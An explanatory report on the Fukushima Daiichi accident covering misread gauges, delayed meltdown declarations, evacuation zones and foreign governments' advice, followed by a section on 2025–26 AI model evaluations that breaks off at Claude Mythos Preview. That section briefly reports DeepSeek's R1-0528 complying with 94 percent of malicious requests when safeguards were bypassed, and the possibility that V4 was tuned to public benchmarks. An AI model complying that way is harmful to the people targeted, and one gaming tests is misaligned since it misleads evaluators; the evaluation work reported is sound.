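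At 4:42 p.m., Unit 1's water gauge came back on. The level fell 60 centimeters in 14 minutes before the reading disappeared. At about 5:15 p.m., engineers in the plant's emergency center calculated that the water would reach the top of the fuel in an hour, at about 6:15 p.m. The forecast was good. TEPCO's later computer analysis put that moment at about 6:10 p.m., and the simulations that the National Research Council reviewed put it between about 5:15 and 5:45 p.m.

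Within two hours of the tsunami, the engineers had worked out roughly when the fuel would be exposed. But neither the emergency center nor headquarters concluded that the condenser must have stopped, even though a working condenser would have kept the water level up. At 5:50 p.m., operators who went to check the condenser's tank turned back when the radiation at the reactor building's door exceeded their meter's maximum. The Investigation Committee thought the core was probably already becoming exposed by then.

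At 6:18 p.m., a few indicator lamps came on and showed that two of the valves were closed. The operators opened them, saw only a little steam, and closed one again at 6:25 because they feared the tank was running dry and a pipe might break. The emergency center heard about the opening but not the closing. The shift supervisor remembered reporting that the condenser was not working properly. The man who took his call took him to mean that the tank might need more water, which he considered a simple job.

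The emergency center therefore believed that Unit 1 had cooling and worried more about Unit 2. At 7:35 p.m., TEPCO announced that the condenser was cooling Unit 1, which it later marked as false in a list of its press notices. The regulator's inspectors were in the room next to the emergency center and could have questioned this. They passed on the center's information by phone, and the committee found no evidence that they gave any advice. Wasil, Smith and colleagues proposed resident inspectors for AI companies, but such inspectors add little if they only relay what the company says.

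At 9:19 p.m., the water gauge showed a level 20 centimeters above the fuel, which was almost certainly wrong. The gauge compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that in a separate pipe that was supposed to stay full. A small difference meant a high water level. As the containment heated up, water boiled out of the pipe, which reduced the difference and made the reactor look fuller than it was. The committee noted that the staff had reason to doubt the reading, since the level had been falling quickly that afternoon and nobody had added water since. The emergency center did not fully accept that the condenser had stopped until about 11:50 p.m., eight hours after the tsunami.

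### Units 2 and 3

At Unit 2, staff made the opposite mistake. Operators had started a steam-driven cooling pump just before they lost power, and its valves stayed open. The pump ran for almost three days, but on the first evening nobody could confirm that it was working. At about 10 p.m., workers took a reading inside the reactor building and found 3.4 meters of water above the fuel. The pump failed on March 14, when the plant's available fire engines were in use at other reactors.

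Unit 3's operators could read its main instruments for more than a day. Early on March 13, they shut off its last high-pressure pump, which they thought might fail, and planned to inject water at low pressure instead. But they could not open the valves needed to lower the reactor's pressure, and the site superintendent didn't learn that the pump was off until more than an hour later. The staff had more time at Unit 3 because its instruments were better, but the cooling still stopped before they had a replacement ready.

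### Judging the cores from outside

On March 12, monitoring teams detected radioactive cesium near the plant. Intact fuel tubes hold cesium in, so finding it outside meant some fuel was damaged. Radioactive iodine was a further clue because its main form, iodine-131, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a large amount must come from a recently running reactor, not from fuel stored for months. Detecting these elements did not reveal how many tubes had burst or whether any fuel had melted.

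The explosions were strong evidence of hydrogen, most likely from overheated cladding. But they were a poor guide to which reactors were damaged. Unit 4's building exploded on March 15 although its reactor contained no fuel, which led to fears about its spent fuel pool. The hydrogen had probably come from Unit 3 through shared ventilation pipes. Unit 2's core was badly damaged, but its building did not explode, perhaps because a panel had blown out of the wall and let the hydrogen escape.

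At 9 a.m. on March 15, the radiation at the plant's main gate reached about 12 millisieverts an hour. At that rate, a person standing there would have received 100 millisieverts in a little over eight hours, and international guidance calls for urgent protective action at that dose. The reading showed that a large release was under way, but not which reactor was responsible or how much had escaped, because a single monitor measures only what the wind carries past it. If the wind had been blowing out to sea, the reading could have been low even during a large release.

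Rising pressure inside a containment was a useful warning. Unit 1's reached 0.84 megapascals, almost twice what it was designed for, so there was a danger of a leak or rupture. A fall in pressure was harder to interpret, since it could mean that venting had worked, that the containment had broken, or that the gauge had failed. On March 15, staff heard a loud noise and saw the pressure drop in the lower part of Unit 2's containment. According to the National Research Council, the noise came from the explosion at Unit 4, and the pressure drop was apparently a faulty reading.

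TEPCO's most direct evidence came from radiation monitors inside the containments. From their readings, it estimated that 55 percent of the fuel assemblies in Unit 1 and 25 percent of those in Unit 3 were damaged as of March 14, a spokesperson told The Japan Times (2016). Such readings mainly measure radioactive material that has leaked from burst fuel tubes. The tubes can burst at around 1,000 °C, while uranium fuel melts at about 2,800 °C, so the percentages did not show how much fuel had melted.

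### When officials called it a meltdown

On the afternoon of March 12, shortly before Unit 1 exploded, Koichiro Nakamura of the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's nuclear regulator, told reporters that the reactor's core might be melting. He based this on the cesium. That evening, the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that TEPCO accepted the possibility, according to a translation quoted by Physics Forums user etudiant. NISA soon replaced Nakamura as its spokesman, and TEPCO spoke of "core damage" until May.

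| Date | Public judgment |
|---|---|
| March 11, 2011 | TEPCO says the condenser is cooling Unit 1 |
| March 12 | Nakamura says the core may be melting, and NISA provisionally rates the accident at level 4 |
| March 18 | NISA raises the rating to level 5 |
| April 12 | NISA raises the rating to level 7 |
| May 12 to 24 | TEPCO confirms melting, first in Unit 1 and then in Units 2 and 3 |
| June 2011 | The government says that fuel may have melted through the reactor vessels |
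| February 24, 2016 | TEPCO discloses that its manual had a criterion for declaring a meltdown |

These levels are from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), on which each step up represents an accident roughly ten times as severe. Only the 1986 Chernobyl accident had previously reached level 7, the highest. NISA raised the rating from 5 to 7 after estimating that the plant had released radioactive material equivalent to about 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, far above the level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands. Most of it had escaped in March. The rating changed in April because the estimate had changed, though it could easily have given the impression that the plant had become more dangerous that month.

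In May, workers recalibrated Unit 1's water gauge and found the water below where the fuel should have been. TEPCO then published an analysis in which most of the core had melted within about 16 hours of the earthquake. TEPCO reported computer analyses of all three reactors to NISA on May 23, according to *Situation of Each Unit etc. at Fukushima NPS*, a chapter of the government's June report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Power Magazine described the June report as the first official admission that fuel may have melted through the vessels.

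### Missing data and avoided words

A shortage of data explains much of the delay in establishing where the fuel was and how much had melted, but not why TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" after March 14. TEPCO's *Notification and Reporting Status at the Time of the Accident* (2016) disclosed that the company's manual in use during the accident defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent of the core. TEPCO had estimated the damage at eleven times that threshold in Unit 1 and five times in Unit 3. It had reported the damage figures to the authorities, but later told a committee in Niigata Prefecture that there had been no basis for declaring a meltdown.

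Three lawyers whom TEPCO asked to investigate reported on June 16, 2016, that Masataka Shimizu, the company's president during the accident, had told staff not to use the word "meltdown" in public. They thought it highly likely that the government had pressured him, according to The Japan Times (2016). *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown* reports that Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman in 2011, denied this and criticized the lawyers for not establishing who had given Shimizu such an instruction. A later joint inquiry by Niigata Prefecture and TEPCO attributed the decision to Shimizu himself.

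The lawyers found it difficult to call the delay a deliberate cover-up and did not consider it illegal, according to the Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to ‘coverup’ during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016). Five days after their report, TEPCO (2016) apologized for its former leaders' instruction. Whoever was behind the instruction, TEPCO could have told the public on March 14 that its damage estimates met its own definition of a meltdown and that it did not yet know how much fuel had melted.

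### How the inquiries divided the blame

The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) criticizes TEPCO's staff for not understanding the condenser, a failure that in its view delayed the injection of water. It also faults the government's handling of information. Ministers met on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office, while the officials who were supposed to coordinate the response sat in the basement and barely knew what the ministers were discussing. NISA's staff noticed that information was arriving slowly but did not think of installing a terminal for TEPCO's videoconference system. The government was reluctant to release radiation measurements promptly.

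The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed its own commission, which in 2012 called the accident man-made. It put more of the blame on collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government before 2011, and criticized the prime minister's office for disrupting the chain of command. In a 2015 report, the IAEA emphasized a widespread belief in Japan that its nuclear plants were too safe for such an accident. These explanations are compatible. Operators were poorly trained for a total loss of power because their company and its regulator had not seriously prepared for one.

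The inquiries disagreed about whether the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The Diet's commission could not rule out a small leak in the reactor's pipes. The government's Investigation Committee found that the recorded pressure had risen and fallen as the operators opened and closed the condenser's valve, as expected if the pipes were intact. The IAEA also found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety systems. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from its 2012 final report, explained that radiation had made it difficult to inspect the reactors directly and that some causes were still uncertain.

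### The widening evacuation zones

The authorities could not wait for a diagnosis before moving people. Callen and Homma list the successive instructions in *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public*.

| Date and time | Instruction |
|---|---|
| March 11, 8:50 p.m. | Local government: evacuate within 2 km |
| March 11, 9:23 p.m. | National government: evacuate within 3 km, stay indoors from 3 to 10 km |
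| March 12, 5:44 a.m. | Evacuate within 10 km |
| March 12, 6:25 p.m. | Evacuate within 20 km |
| March 15, 11:00 a.m. | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km |
| March 25 | Voluntary evacuation from 20 to 30 km |

The first two orders came 33 minutes apart because the local and national governments had not coordinated them. Later orders came in response to worsening conditions at the plant. Several people therefore had to move more than once, and each new order made the previous one look like a mistake. But the national government could see that people nearby were in danger without knowing how much fuel had melted, and it ordered the 20-kilometer evacuation more than two days before the largest release, which Callen and Homma date to the morning of March 15.

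Evacuating was also dangerous. Callen and Homma attribute 51 possibly preventable deaths to the unsafe evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes. Patients from one hospital traveled more than 200 kilometers over about ten hours, some without medical staff. Shelters would accept them only after checking for contamination, although any radioactive material on their skin or clothes would not have been a significant danger. By contrast, in 2013 a United Nations scientific committee found no health effects among the public that it could attribute to radiation.

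### What SPEEDI could predict

Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where wind would carry radioactive material. To predict doses, it needed data on how much of each substance the plant was releasing, and when. These data were supposed to come from the plant, but the loss of power and communications cut them off. SPEEDI's operators instead assumed a constant release of one becquerel an hour, a tiny amount chosen for convenience.

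The result scales with the size of the release. If C₁ is the predicted concentration at a village for a release of one becquerel an hour, the concentration for Q becquerels an hour is Q × C₁. If C₁ is ten times higher in a village northwest of the plant than in one to the south, the northwestern village will get ten times as much, whatever Q is. But nobody can tell whether that amount is harmless without knowing Q. If the reactor starts leaking six hours later, when the wind has turned, the southern village may get more.

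The government's Investigation Committee argued that even these limited predictions could have helped people choose safer routes and destinations, though it accepted that the evacuation zones might have been the same. Callen and Homma consider such models unreliable for urgent decisions, because people have to leave before or shortly after a release and nobody can predict when a damaged containment will leak. They recommend evacuating in every direction. After the accident, Japan removed dose predictions from its guidance on urgent protection.

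Each argument is stronger at a different point in the accident. On March 12, a wind forecast would have been a weak reason to choose one road over another, because nobody knew when the main release would come. By the afternoon of March 15, gate readings had shown that a large release was under way, and a warning about places downwind would have been much more useful.

On March 23, the government published a SPEEDI map of the contamination, dated March 12, and some evacuees realized they had fled to heavily contaminated places. SPEEDI's operators had produced the map by working backward from radiation measurements taken after the March 12 evacuation order, so the officials who chose the evacuation zone could not have seen it. The government did not make this clear when it published the map, and many people thought it had possessed better predictions than it did.

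### Thirty kilometers to the northwest

On March 15, rain brought radioactive material down in a band northwest of the plant rather than in a circle around it. That evening, monitoring teams measured 200 to 300 microsieverts an hour at some places outside the 20-kilometer zone, and on March 17 they measured 170 at a point 30 kilometers northwest. An American aerial survey soon helped map the affected area.

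In April, the government decided to relocate people from areas where they could receive 20 millisieverts in a year. At a constant 170 microsieverts an hour, someone who stayed outdoors would have received that much in about five days. Actual doses built up more slowly because people spent time indoors and the radiation weakened as short-lived substances decayed. Even so, the readings were high enough to justify a quick decision.

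The IAEA told Japan on March 30 that soil samples from the village of Iitate, more than 30 kilometers from the plant, had exceeded one of the agency's criteria for evacuation. Japan had not set in advance a radiation level at which people had to leave contaminated land, and local governments worried that a larger zone would alarm residents. The government announced the relocation area on April 22, and people began to move out on May 15, two months after the first high readings.

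## Fukushima Daiichi: what the British and American governments concluded from abroad

While TEPCO's engineers tried to work out what was happening inside the reactors, governments thousands of kilometers away had to advise their own citizens in Japan. By March 15, 2011, Britain's scientific advisers had concluded that nobody needed to leave Tokyo. On March 16, when Japan had evacuated the area within 20 kilometers of the plant, the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended that Americans within 50 miles (80 kilometers) leave. Both governments relied heavily on news reports and secondhand information. Their advice did not conflict, because it concerned different places, and by March 18 Britain had also adopted an 80-kilometer zone.

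### How Britain built its worst case

The prime minister called a meeting of COBR, the British ministers' emergency committee. The committee wanted to know whether Britons should leave Japan and whether the embassy should leave Tokyo. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, convened the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose members he picked to suit the crisis. Eleven people joined its first meeting on the afternoon of March 13, six by telephone. They included people from the health and safety agencies, the weather service and the National Nuclear Laboratory. SAGE met ten times in the next month.

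According to the minutes, reposted to an engineering mailing list in *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas 2013), the group had little information. It came from international organizations and websites, and none came directly from the Japanese authorities. Members heard that the three reactors shut for maintenance posed no threat, but within two days the fuel pool of one of them became the main worry. They thought it most likely that the cooling would hold and releases would stay modest. By then it was 11:30 p.m. in Japan, and the cores of Units 1 and 3 were already damaged.

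This mistake did little harm because SAGE based its advice on a *reasonable worst case*, the most severe outcome that advisers think plausible enough to plan for. SAGE assumed that the cooling failed, pressure burst a reactor vessel, and molten fuel reacted explosively with the concrete below, throwing radioactive material up to 500 meters into the air. Material that rises higher travels farther before it settles. SAGE also assumed that the wind blew toward Tokyo and that rain washed the material down onto the city. It concluded that very little would reach Tokyo, and that people could protect themselves by staying indoors while the cloud passed.

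On March 15, after the explosion at Unit 4, SAGE adopted a more severe case, which assumed releases from all three reactor cores and from pools holding the equivalent of six more cores. It admitted that it did not know what was in the pools. It still advised unanimously that Britons did not need to leave the Tokyo area, and it thought an exclusion zone of 20 to 30 kilometers should normally be enough.

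The assumed amount of fuel had therefore grown from about one core to nine in two days, but the advice had not changed. *Fukushima* (Beddington, 2011), a set of slides presented that May, helps explain why. In a worst case that included a cascade of meltdowns and pool failures, a child who stayed outdoors in Tokyo for 48 hours would receive about 3 millisieverts, roughly what people get from natural sources in fifteen months. The highest dose at 80 kilometers was 9.7 millisieverts. If the release height and the weather stay the same, the dose is proportional to the amount released, so the release could have been about thirty times larger before the Tokyo dose reached 100 millisieverts, the international threshold for urgent action. Tokyo's distance from the plant, more than 200 kilometers, left room for large errors about the fuel.

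The slide's thyroid doses are less plausible because they are lower than its whole-body doses. Reactors release radioactive iodine, which the thyroid concentrates, so the thyroid figures probably leave out part of the exposure.

SAGE's reasoning was weaker for areas near the plant. It pointed out that the Soviet authorities had used a 30-kilometer zone after Chernobyl, and that there was no evidence a larger one would have done much more to prevent health effects from direct radiation. But evidence about direct radiation is of little use in judging the risk of living for years on contaminated land. The Soviet authorities later relocated many people from well outside the zone, and Japan had to do the same at Iitate.

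### Why the Americans thought a pool was dry

In February 2012, the NRC released more than 3,000 pages of transcripts of its phone calls during the crisis. They show that its engineers understood the general process well. Late in the afternoon of March 11 in Washington, an official, Bill Ruland, said core damage could be starting about then, according to The Japan Times' *Transcripts sketch out NRC's 3/11 confusion* (2012). It had begun at Unit 1 roughly half a day earlier. Ruland also complained that the agency was "dying in a sea of silence."

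The lack of information mattered most for Unit 4's spent fuel pool. Hydrogen exploded in the Unit 4 building on March 15. The reactor was empty, so the only apparent source of hydrogen inside the building was the fuel in the pool, which could have produced it only if the pool had lost enough water for the fuel to overheat. TEPCO's later account, quoted in the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016), says that both the NRC and Japan's regulator, NISA, insisted that the water had dropped and exposed the fuel.

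Other reports seemed to fit. According to Kyodo News' *Fire breaks out again at Fukushima’s No. 4 reactor* (2011), TEPCO had said on March 15 that the water in a pool might be boiling and its level might have fallen, and workers saw flames in the building that day and the next. Investigators later attributed the fires to lubricating oil. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, said Japanese utility officials had told his staff in Tokyo that the water was nearly or completely gone, according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Crisis Worsens as U.S. Warns of a Large Radiation Release*. One NRC official thought the pool's walls had "crumbled." Nobody had measured the water level.

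On March 16, Jaczko told Congress that "there is no water in the spent fuel pool" (CNN, 2011). After the hearing, he said that he hoped his information was wrong but that his staff considered it reliable (Fox News, *No water in spent fuel pool of Japan plant*). TEPCO and NISA denied that the pool was dry.

Charles Casto, Jaczko's most senior aide in Japan, also doubted that the pool was dry. Associated Press' *NRC officials doubted US claim on Japan crisis* (2012) quotes a call later on March 16 in which Casto told Jaczko that the pool had contained some water "as of five o'clock yesterday" and that calling it dry was "probably inaccurate." If Casto meant 5 p.m. in Japan, which was 4 a.m. in Washington on the day of the hearing, evidence against the claim existed before Jaczko made it.

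Casto wasn't certain either, and later said that the pool might not have been dry but certainly wasn't full. TEPCO sent a helicopter over the plant on the afternoon of March 16, and concluded from the crew's observations and a video that water covered the fuel. In a call on March 18, recorded in NRC's *Japan's Fukushima Daiichi ET Audio File* (2011), Casto said of a video that supposedly confirmed this, "That video doesn't confirm anything." He had so little direct contact with TEPCO that he was asking the Japanese defense ministry to find out what the company was thinking.

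### What a calculation could have shown

The pools in Units 1 to 4 were almost 12 meters deep, and the fuel stood in racks at the bottom under about 7 meters of water. When the power failed, each pool lost its pumps, thermometers and level gauges. The gauges would have been of limited use anyway, since they covered only about the top 30 centimeters. According to the National Academies, nobody had data on water levels or temperatures for almost two weeks, although their study also includes a reading of about 84 °C in Unit 4's pool on March 14.

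Even without gauges, engineers could estimate how fast a pool would lose water from the heat of its fuel. The last column of the table assumes that the pool starts full, does not leak and receives no new water.

| Pool | Heat from the fuel (megawatts) | Cesium-137 (million curies) | Days until water falls to half the fuel's height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.18 | 4.4 | 229 |
| Unit 2 | 0.62 | 12.1 | 63 |
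| Unit 3 | 0.54 | 10.6 | 74 |
| Unit 4 | 2.26 | 23.9 | 16 |

Unit 4's pool was the most dangerous because it also held the reactor's whole core. The pool contained more long-lived cesium-137 than the three damaged reactors combined. Together, the four pools held about as much cesium-137 as eight reactor cores, so SAGE's guess of six was reasonable.

About 2.1 megawatts of Unit 4's heat went into the water, after small losses to the air and the concrete. The pool held 1,383 tonnes of water at about 30 °C, and the National Academies estimated that it would settle at 88 °C. The time needed to heat it is the mass of the water multiplied by its heat capacity and the rise in temperature, divided by the power:

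(1,383,000 kg × 4,184 J/kg·°C × 58 °C) / 2,100,000 W ≈ 160,000 seconds, or 1.9 days

After that, nearly all the heat goes into evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.3 million joules, so the pool would lose 0.9 kilograms a second, or 79 tonnes a day. That would lower the surface by about 65 centimeters a day.

The explosion came roughly 3.6 days after cooling stopped. By then, evaporation would have lowered the water by only about 1.1 meters, and the earthquake may have splashed out another half meter. That would have left more than 5 meters of water above the racks, so heat alone could not have exposed the fuel before the explosion. The pool could have been the source of the hydrogen only if the earthquake had made it leak, because any damage the explosion did to the walls would have come too late.

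TEPCO made a similar argument about heat at the time, but that argument could not rule out a leak. Its other argument, that radiation around the building was too low for the pool to have drained, addressed that possibility better. Three meters of water above the racks reduces the dose beside the pool to almost nothing. If the water fell to the top of the racks, a person there would get about 5 sieverts an hour, which can kill. But the three damaged reactors had already contaminated the site, so people who distrusted TEPCO had some reason to distrust its interpretation of the readings.

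The engineers who blamed the pool reasoned by elimination, which works only if the list of possible sources is complete. They had either not thought of the ventilation pipes from Unit 3, the probable source, or had given them too little weight.

### The steam at Unit 3 and the leak at Unit 4

Observers also misread pictures of the other pools. On March 16, steam billowed from the top of Unit 3, and some thought the fuel in its pool was exposed and reacting with the steam. A later analysis of thermal images traced the steam to the area above the reactor. On March 20, the pool was at about 60 °C, while the area beside the reactor cover was above 100 °C.

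TEPCO concentrated on Unit 3 from March 16 to 20 because it was satisfied that Unit 4's pool had water but could not see into Unit 3's. Helicopters dropped water on the building and fire trucks sprayed it, with little effect. Yet Unit 3's pool had more than two months before its fuel would be in serious danger, while Unit 4's had about two weeks. No one tried to add water to Unit 4's pool until March 20.

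Unit 4's fuel stayed safe partly by luck. Staff had flooded the reactor well (a large cavity next to the pool) and an adjoining pit for the maintenance work. The gates between the well and the pool were tight only while the pool's water pressed them shut. As evaporation lowered the pool below the water level in the well, the pressure reversed and water leaked into the pool around the seals. The National Academies estimated that 650 to 710 tonnes, about half the pool's volume, entered this way between March 16 and April 21.

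The pool's water level was lowest in April, long after the argument in Washington. Workers were judging whether the pool was full from a gauge in a separate tank, but that tank was also catching spray that had missed the pool, so they added too little water. The National Academies estimated that the level fell to less than 2 meters above the racks on April 13 and again on April 20. TEPCO estimated a minimum of 1.5 meters. The estimates are so uncertain that the National Academies could not rule out that some of the fuel was briefly exposed, though inspectors found no damage to the fuel they later removed.

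Without the leak, the water could have fallen well below the top of the fuel in early April. The fuel had also had time to cool, because the reactor had shut down 102 days before the earthquake. If it had shut down only 48 days before and the gates had not leaked, the water would have fallen to half the fuel's height by the time anyone added more.

The NRC corrected itself on June 15, three months after Jaczko's testimony. Its executive director for operations, Bill Borchardt, said the pool was unlikely ever to have gone completely dry, according to eNews Park Forest's *Used Fuel Pool at Fukushima Did Not Go Dry, NRC Staff Concludes* (2011). The change was due to newly obtained video, according to a news report quoted in Atomic Insights' *NRC Professional Staff Brief*.

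### Fifty miles: error or precaution?

The belief that the pool was dry was a key reason for the 50-mile recommendation, according to the Associated Press, and Jaczko called concern about the pool a factor. Critics can therefore fairly say that the recommendation rested partly on a false belief. In *Technical Lessons Learned from the Fukushima-Daichii Accident and Possible Corrective Actions* (2011), Buongiorno, Ballinger and colleagues, nuclear engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the advice was out of proportion to the actual releases, undermined the Japanese regulator and alarmed the public. They also argued that very large evacuations after an earthquake and tsunami take resources away from the bigger disaster.

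Comparing the advice with the actual releases is a weak objection, because nobody knew on March 16 how much more radioactive material would escape. The MIT group was also too generous to the plant's operators when it said it had so far found no evidence of major human errors. But its points about credibility and the burden of evacuation hold even if the risk was real.

In the NRC's defense, its recommendation did not depend on the pool alone. Jaczko had told White House officials that the worst scenario was probably three meltdowns, which is what happened. Borchardt told him that the agency would recommend evacuating out to 50 miles for a similar accident in the United States, and Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the US Navy's reactor program, agreed. American plants planned evacuations only out to 10 miles, however, so Borchardt was describing a judgment for an exceptional accident, not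 a standing rule. In 2012, NRC officials said their estimates of the radioactivity released had been largely right, but they were assessing their own work.

The choice of radius also depended on how much radiation people should have to accept, so two governments that agreed on the physics could still choose very different radii. US guidance at the time recommended considering evacuation at a projected dose of 10 to 50 millisieverts over four days. Beddington's worst case gave just under 10 millisieverts in two days at 80 kilometers. That makes 80 kilometers a plausible boundary under the American threshold, but it gives no reason for urgent evacuation that far out under the international threshold of 100 millisieverts.

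The burdens and risks of evacuation also differed, so a radius that was sensible for Americans could have been harmful as an order to everyone. The United States was advising a small number of its own citizens, most of whom could leave the country. Japan would have had to move around two million people, many of them already short of food, fuel and shelter, and hospital evacuations within 20 kilometers had already led to deaths.

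The recommendation was therefore a defensible precaution, but Jaczko's statement to Congress did not describe the evidence accurately. He could have said that his staff feared the pool was losing water but could not check. Britain recommended the same radius that week, based on a claim much closer to that.

### Britain's change of advice on March 17

On March 17, Britain began advising its citizens to "consider leaving" Tokyo. Beddington explained the change by telephone the next day, according to notes in Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*. He said the main concern early in the week had been the reactors, but he now also worried that the pools, especially Unit 4's, might dry out, and that fires or small explosions there could release more radiation than the reactors. He said Britain had extended its recommended zone around the plant to 80 kilometers for this reason.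 Britain had discussed the extension with American scientists, who agreed with it, so the British advice is only weak confirmation of the American figure.

The prime minister had also asked for a plausible worst case for Tokyo in bad weather. Beddington said that radiation there would rise for no more than 48 hours and that people could protect themselves by staying indoors with the windows shut. When asked why the government was telling people to consider leaving, he said the reason was disrupted transport and supplies, not radiation. Residents could easily have misunderstood this, because the new advice on Tokyo came out at the same time as the warning about the pools.

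Someone asked Beddington what an implausible worst case would be. He described all the reactors and pools failing together while extreme weather carried the cloud to Tokyo, and said it was "not sensible to consider this." Yet SAGE had considered a very similar scenario three days earlier. He may have meant that a simultaneous failure was much less likely than a cascade. Still, separating reasonable worst cases from unreasonable ones was a matter of judgment, and a listener in Tokyo could not have known where SAGE had drawn the line.

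Beddington also said that the Japanese government could not conceal a worsening accident because people would see explosions at the reactors. Visible explosions were a poor test, because the accident had already worsened at Unit 2, whose building never exploded.

### Measurements from the air

Between March 17 and 19, US Department of Energy teams flew over the area with instruments that detect gamma rays from radioactive material on the ground. They mapped the contaminated strip to the northwest that ground teams had begun to find on March 15, without relying on TEPCO's information or on any assumption about the fuel. The department published its first map on March 22 and said that radiation levels more than 25 miles (40 kilometers) from the plant were too low to require evacuation or relocation.

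Japan's zone was therefore too small to the northwest, and the American circle was much larger than the contamination so far required. But a survey of the ground could not show what the damaged reactors might release later. While the reactors and pools were unstable, the United States could accept the map and still keep its 50-mile advice, as it did for months.

### Japan's own worst case

On March 25, Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave Prime Minister Naoto Kan a worst-case study that the government kept confidential for months. In Kondo's scenario, another hydrogen explosion forces the workers to leave, and cooling stops. The fuel in Unit 4's pool then overheats and releases its cesium, followed by the fuel in the other pools.

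| Worst case | Assumed failure | Harm considered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, March 13 | a reactor vessel bursts | radiation from a passing cloud | a 20 km zone is enough, and Tokyo need not evacuate |
| SAGE, March 15 | three reactors and several pools | radiation from a passing cloud | a 20–30 km zone should normally be enough, and Tokyo need not evacuate |
| Kondo, March 25 | loss of cooling across the plant, including the pools | long-lived contamination of the ground | compulsory relocation could reach 170 km, and voluntary relocation 250 km |

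Kondo's 250-kilometer radius includes Tokyo, and his conclusion differs from SAGE's mostly because they were trying to prevent different harms. SAGE asked whether people in Tokyo would receive a dangerous dose within days, much of which they could avoid by staying indoors. Kondo used the contamination levels at which the Soviet Union had moved people after Chernobyl, which limit the dose from living in a place for years. People facing that long-term exposure have time to leave, but they might not be able to return for decades.

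SAGE's answer suited Britons deciding whether to catch a flight that week, but it would have been a poor guide for a Japanese government planning for the possible loss of its capital. The pool that Kondo worried about did not fail, but it might have without the water from the reactor well.

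## New AI models assessed around their release, 2025 and 2026

People who assess a new AI model can run experiments on it directly, as often as their budget allows, and report within days how many problems in a given set it solves. At Fukushima, by contrast, governments argued about whether a pool contained water because nobody could get close enough to look. Three organizations did much of the testing of new models in 2025 and 2026: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

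The testers' speed is harder to judge because the first assessments of three leading 2026 models (Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) omit how long the testers had access.

### DeepSeek R1: testable at once, disputed for months

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power could test it without DeepSeek's permission. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Outsiders could check that claim in the first week by running both models on the same problems.

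Testing R1 could not establish how much it had cost to train, because the model's weights contain no record of how many chips or failed attempts went into making it. MeriTalk recalled that the launch "sent shockwaves through the technology industry" because a high-performing model had apparently been cheap to make. The most quoted figure, about $5.6 million, came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model that R1 was built on. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and had left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

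CAISI published its evaluation eight months later, on September 30, 2025. It compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates."

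CAISI's comparison hardly bears on the first week's claims, though it sounds like a correction of them. DeepSeek had compared R1 with o1, while CAISI included GPT-5 and other American models released between May and August 2025. R1 could have matched o1 in January and still been far behind the leaders in September. CAISI also measured the cost of using the models, not of training them. It found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

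CAISI's most useful findings were about security. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI was more cautious about the results than Lutnick. It called them preliminary and said its measurements had known "methodological limitations," MeriTalk reported.

The evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, which nobody could have measured in the first week. Another early dispute was whether DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. DeepSeek later disclosed that some of the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, but said it had not included them intentionally. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the statement.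 Outsiders cannot confirm from the weights whether the inclusion was unintentional.

### Eight months behind, or two?

CAISI was much quicker with a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026 and reported on by May 1. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

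To combine results from many tests, CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then found the values that best fitted the results and converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, so if GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, V4 should solve it about 7 percent of the time.

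The two estimates differed largely because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, V4 scored 74 percent and the American model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44 and 60 percent. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to public tests, or it may have chosen to report the tests on which V4 did well. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that a faulty setup was not holding the model back.

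### Claude Mythos Preview: three successes in ten

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Later that month, AISI reported its own tests.

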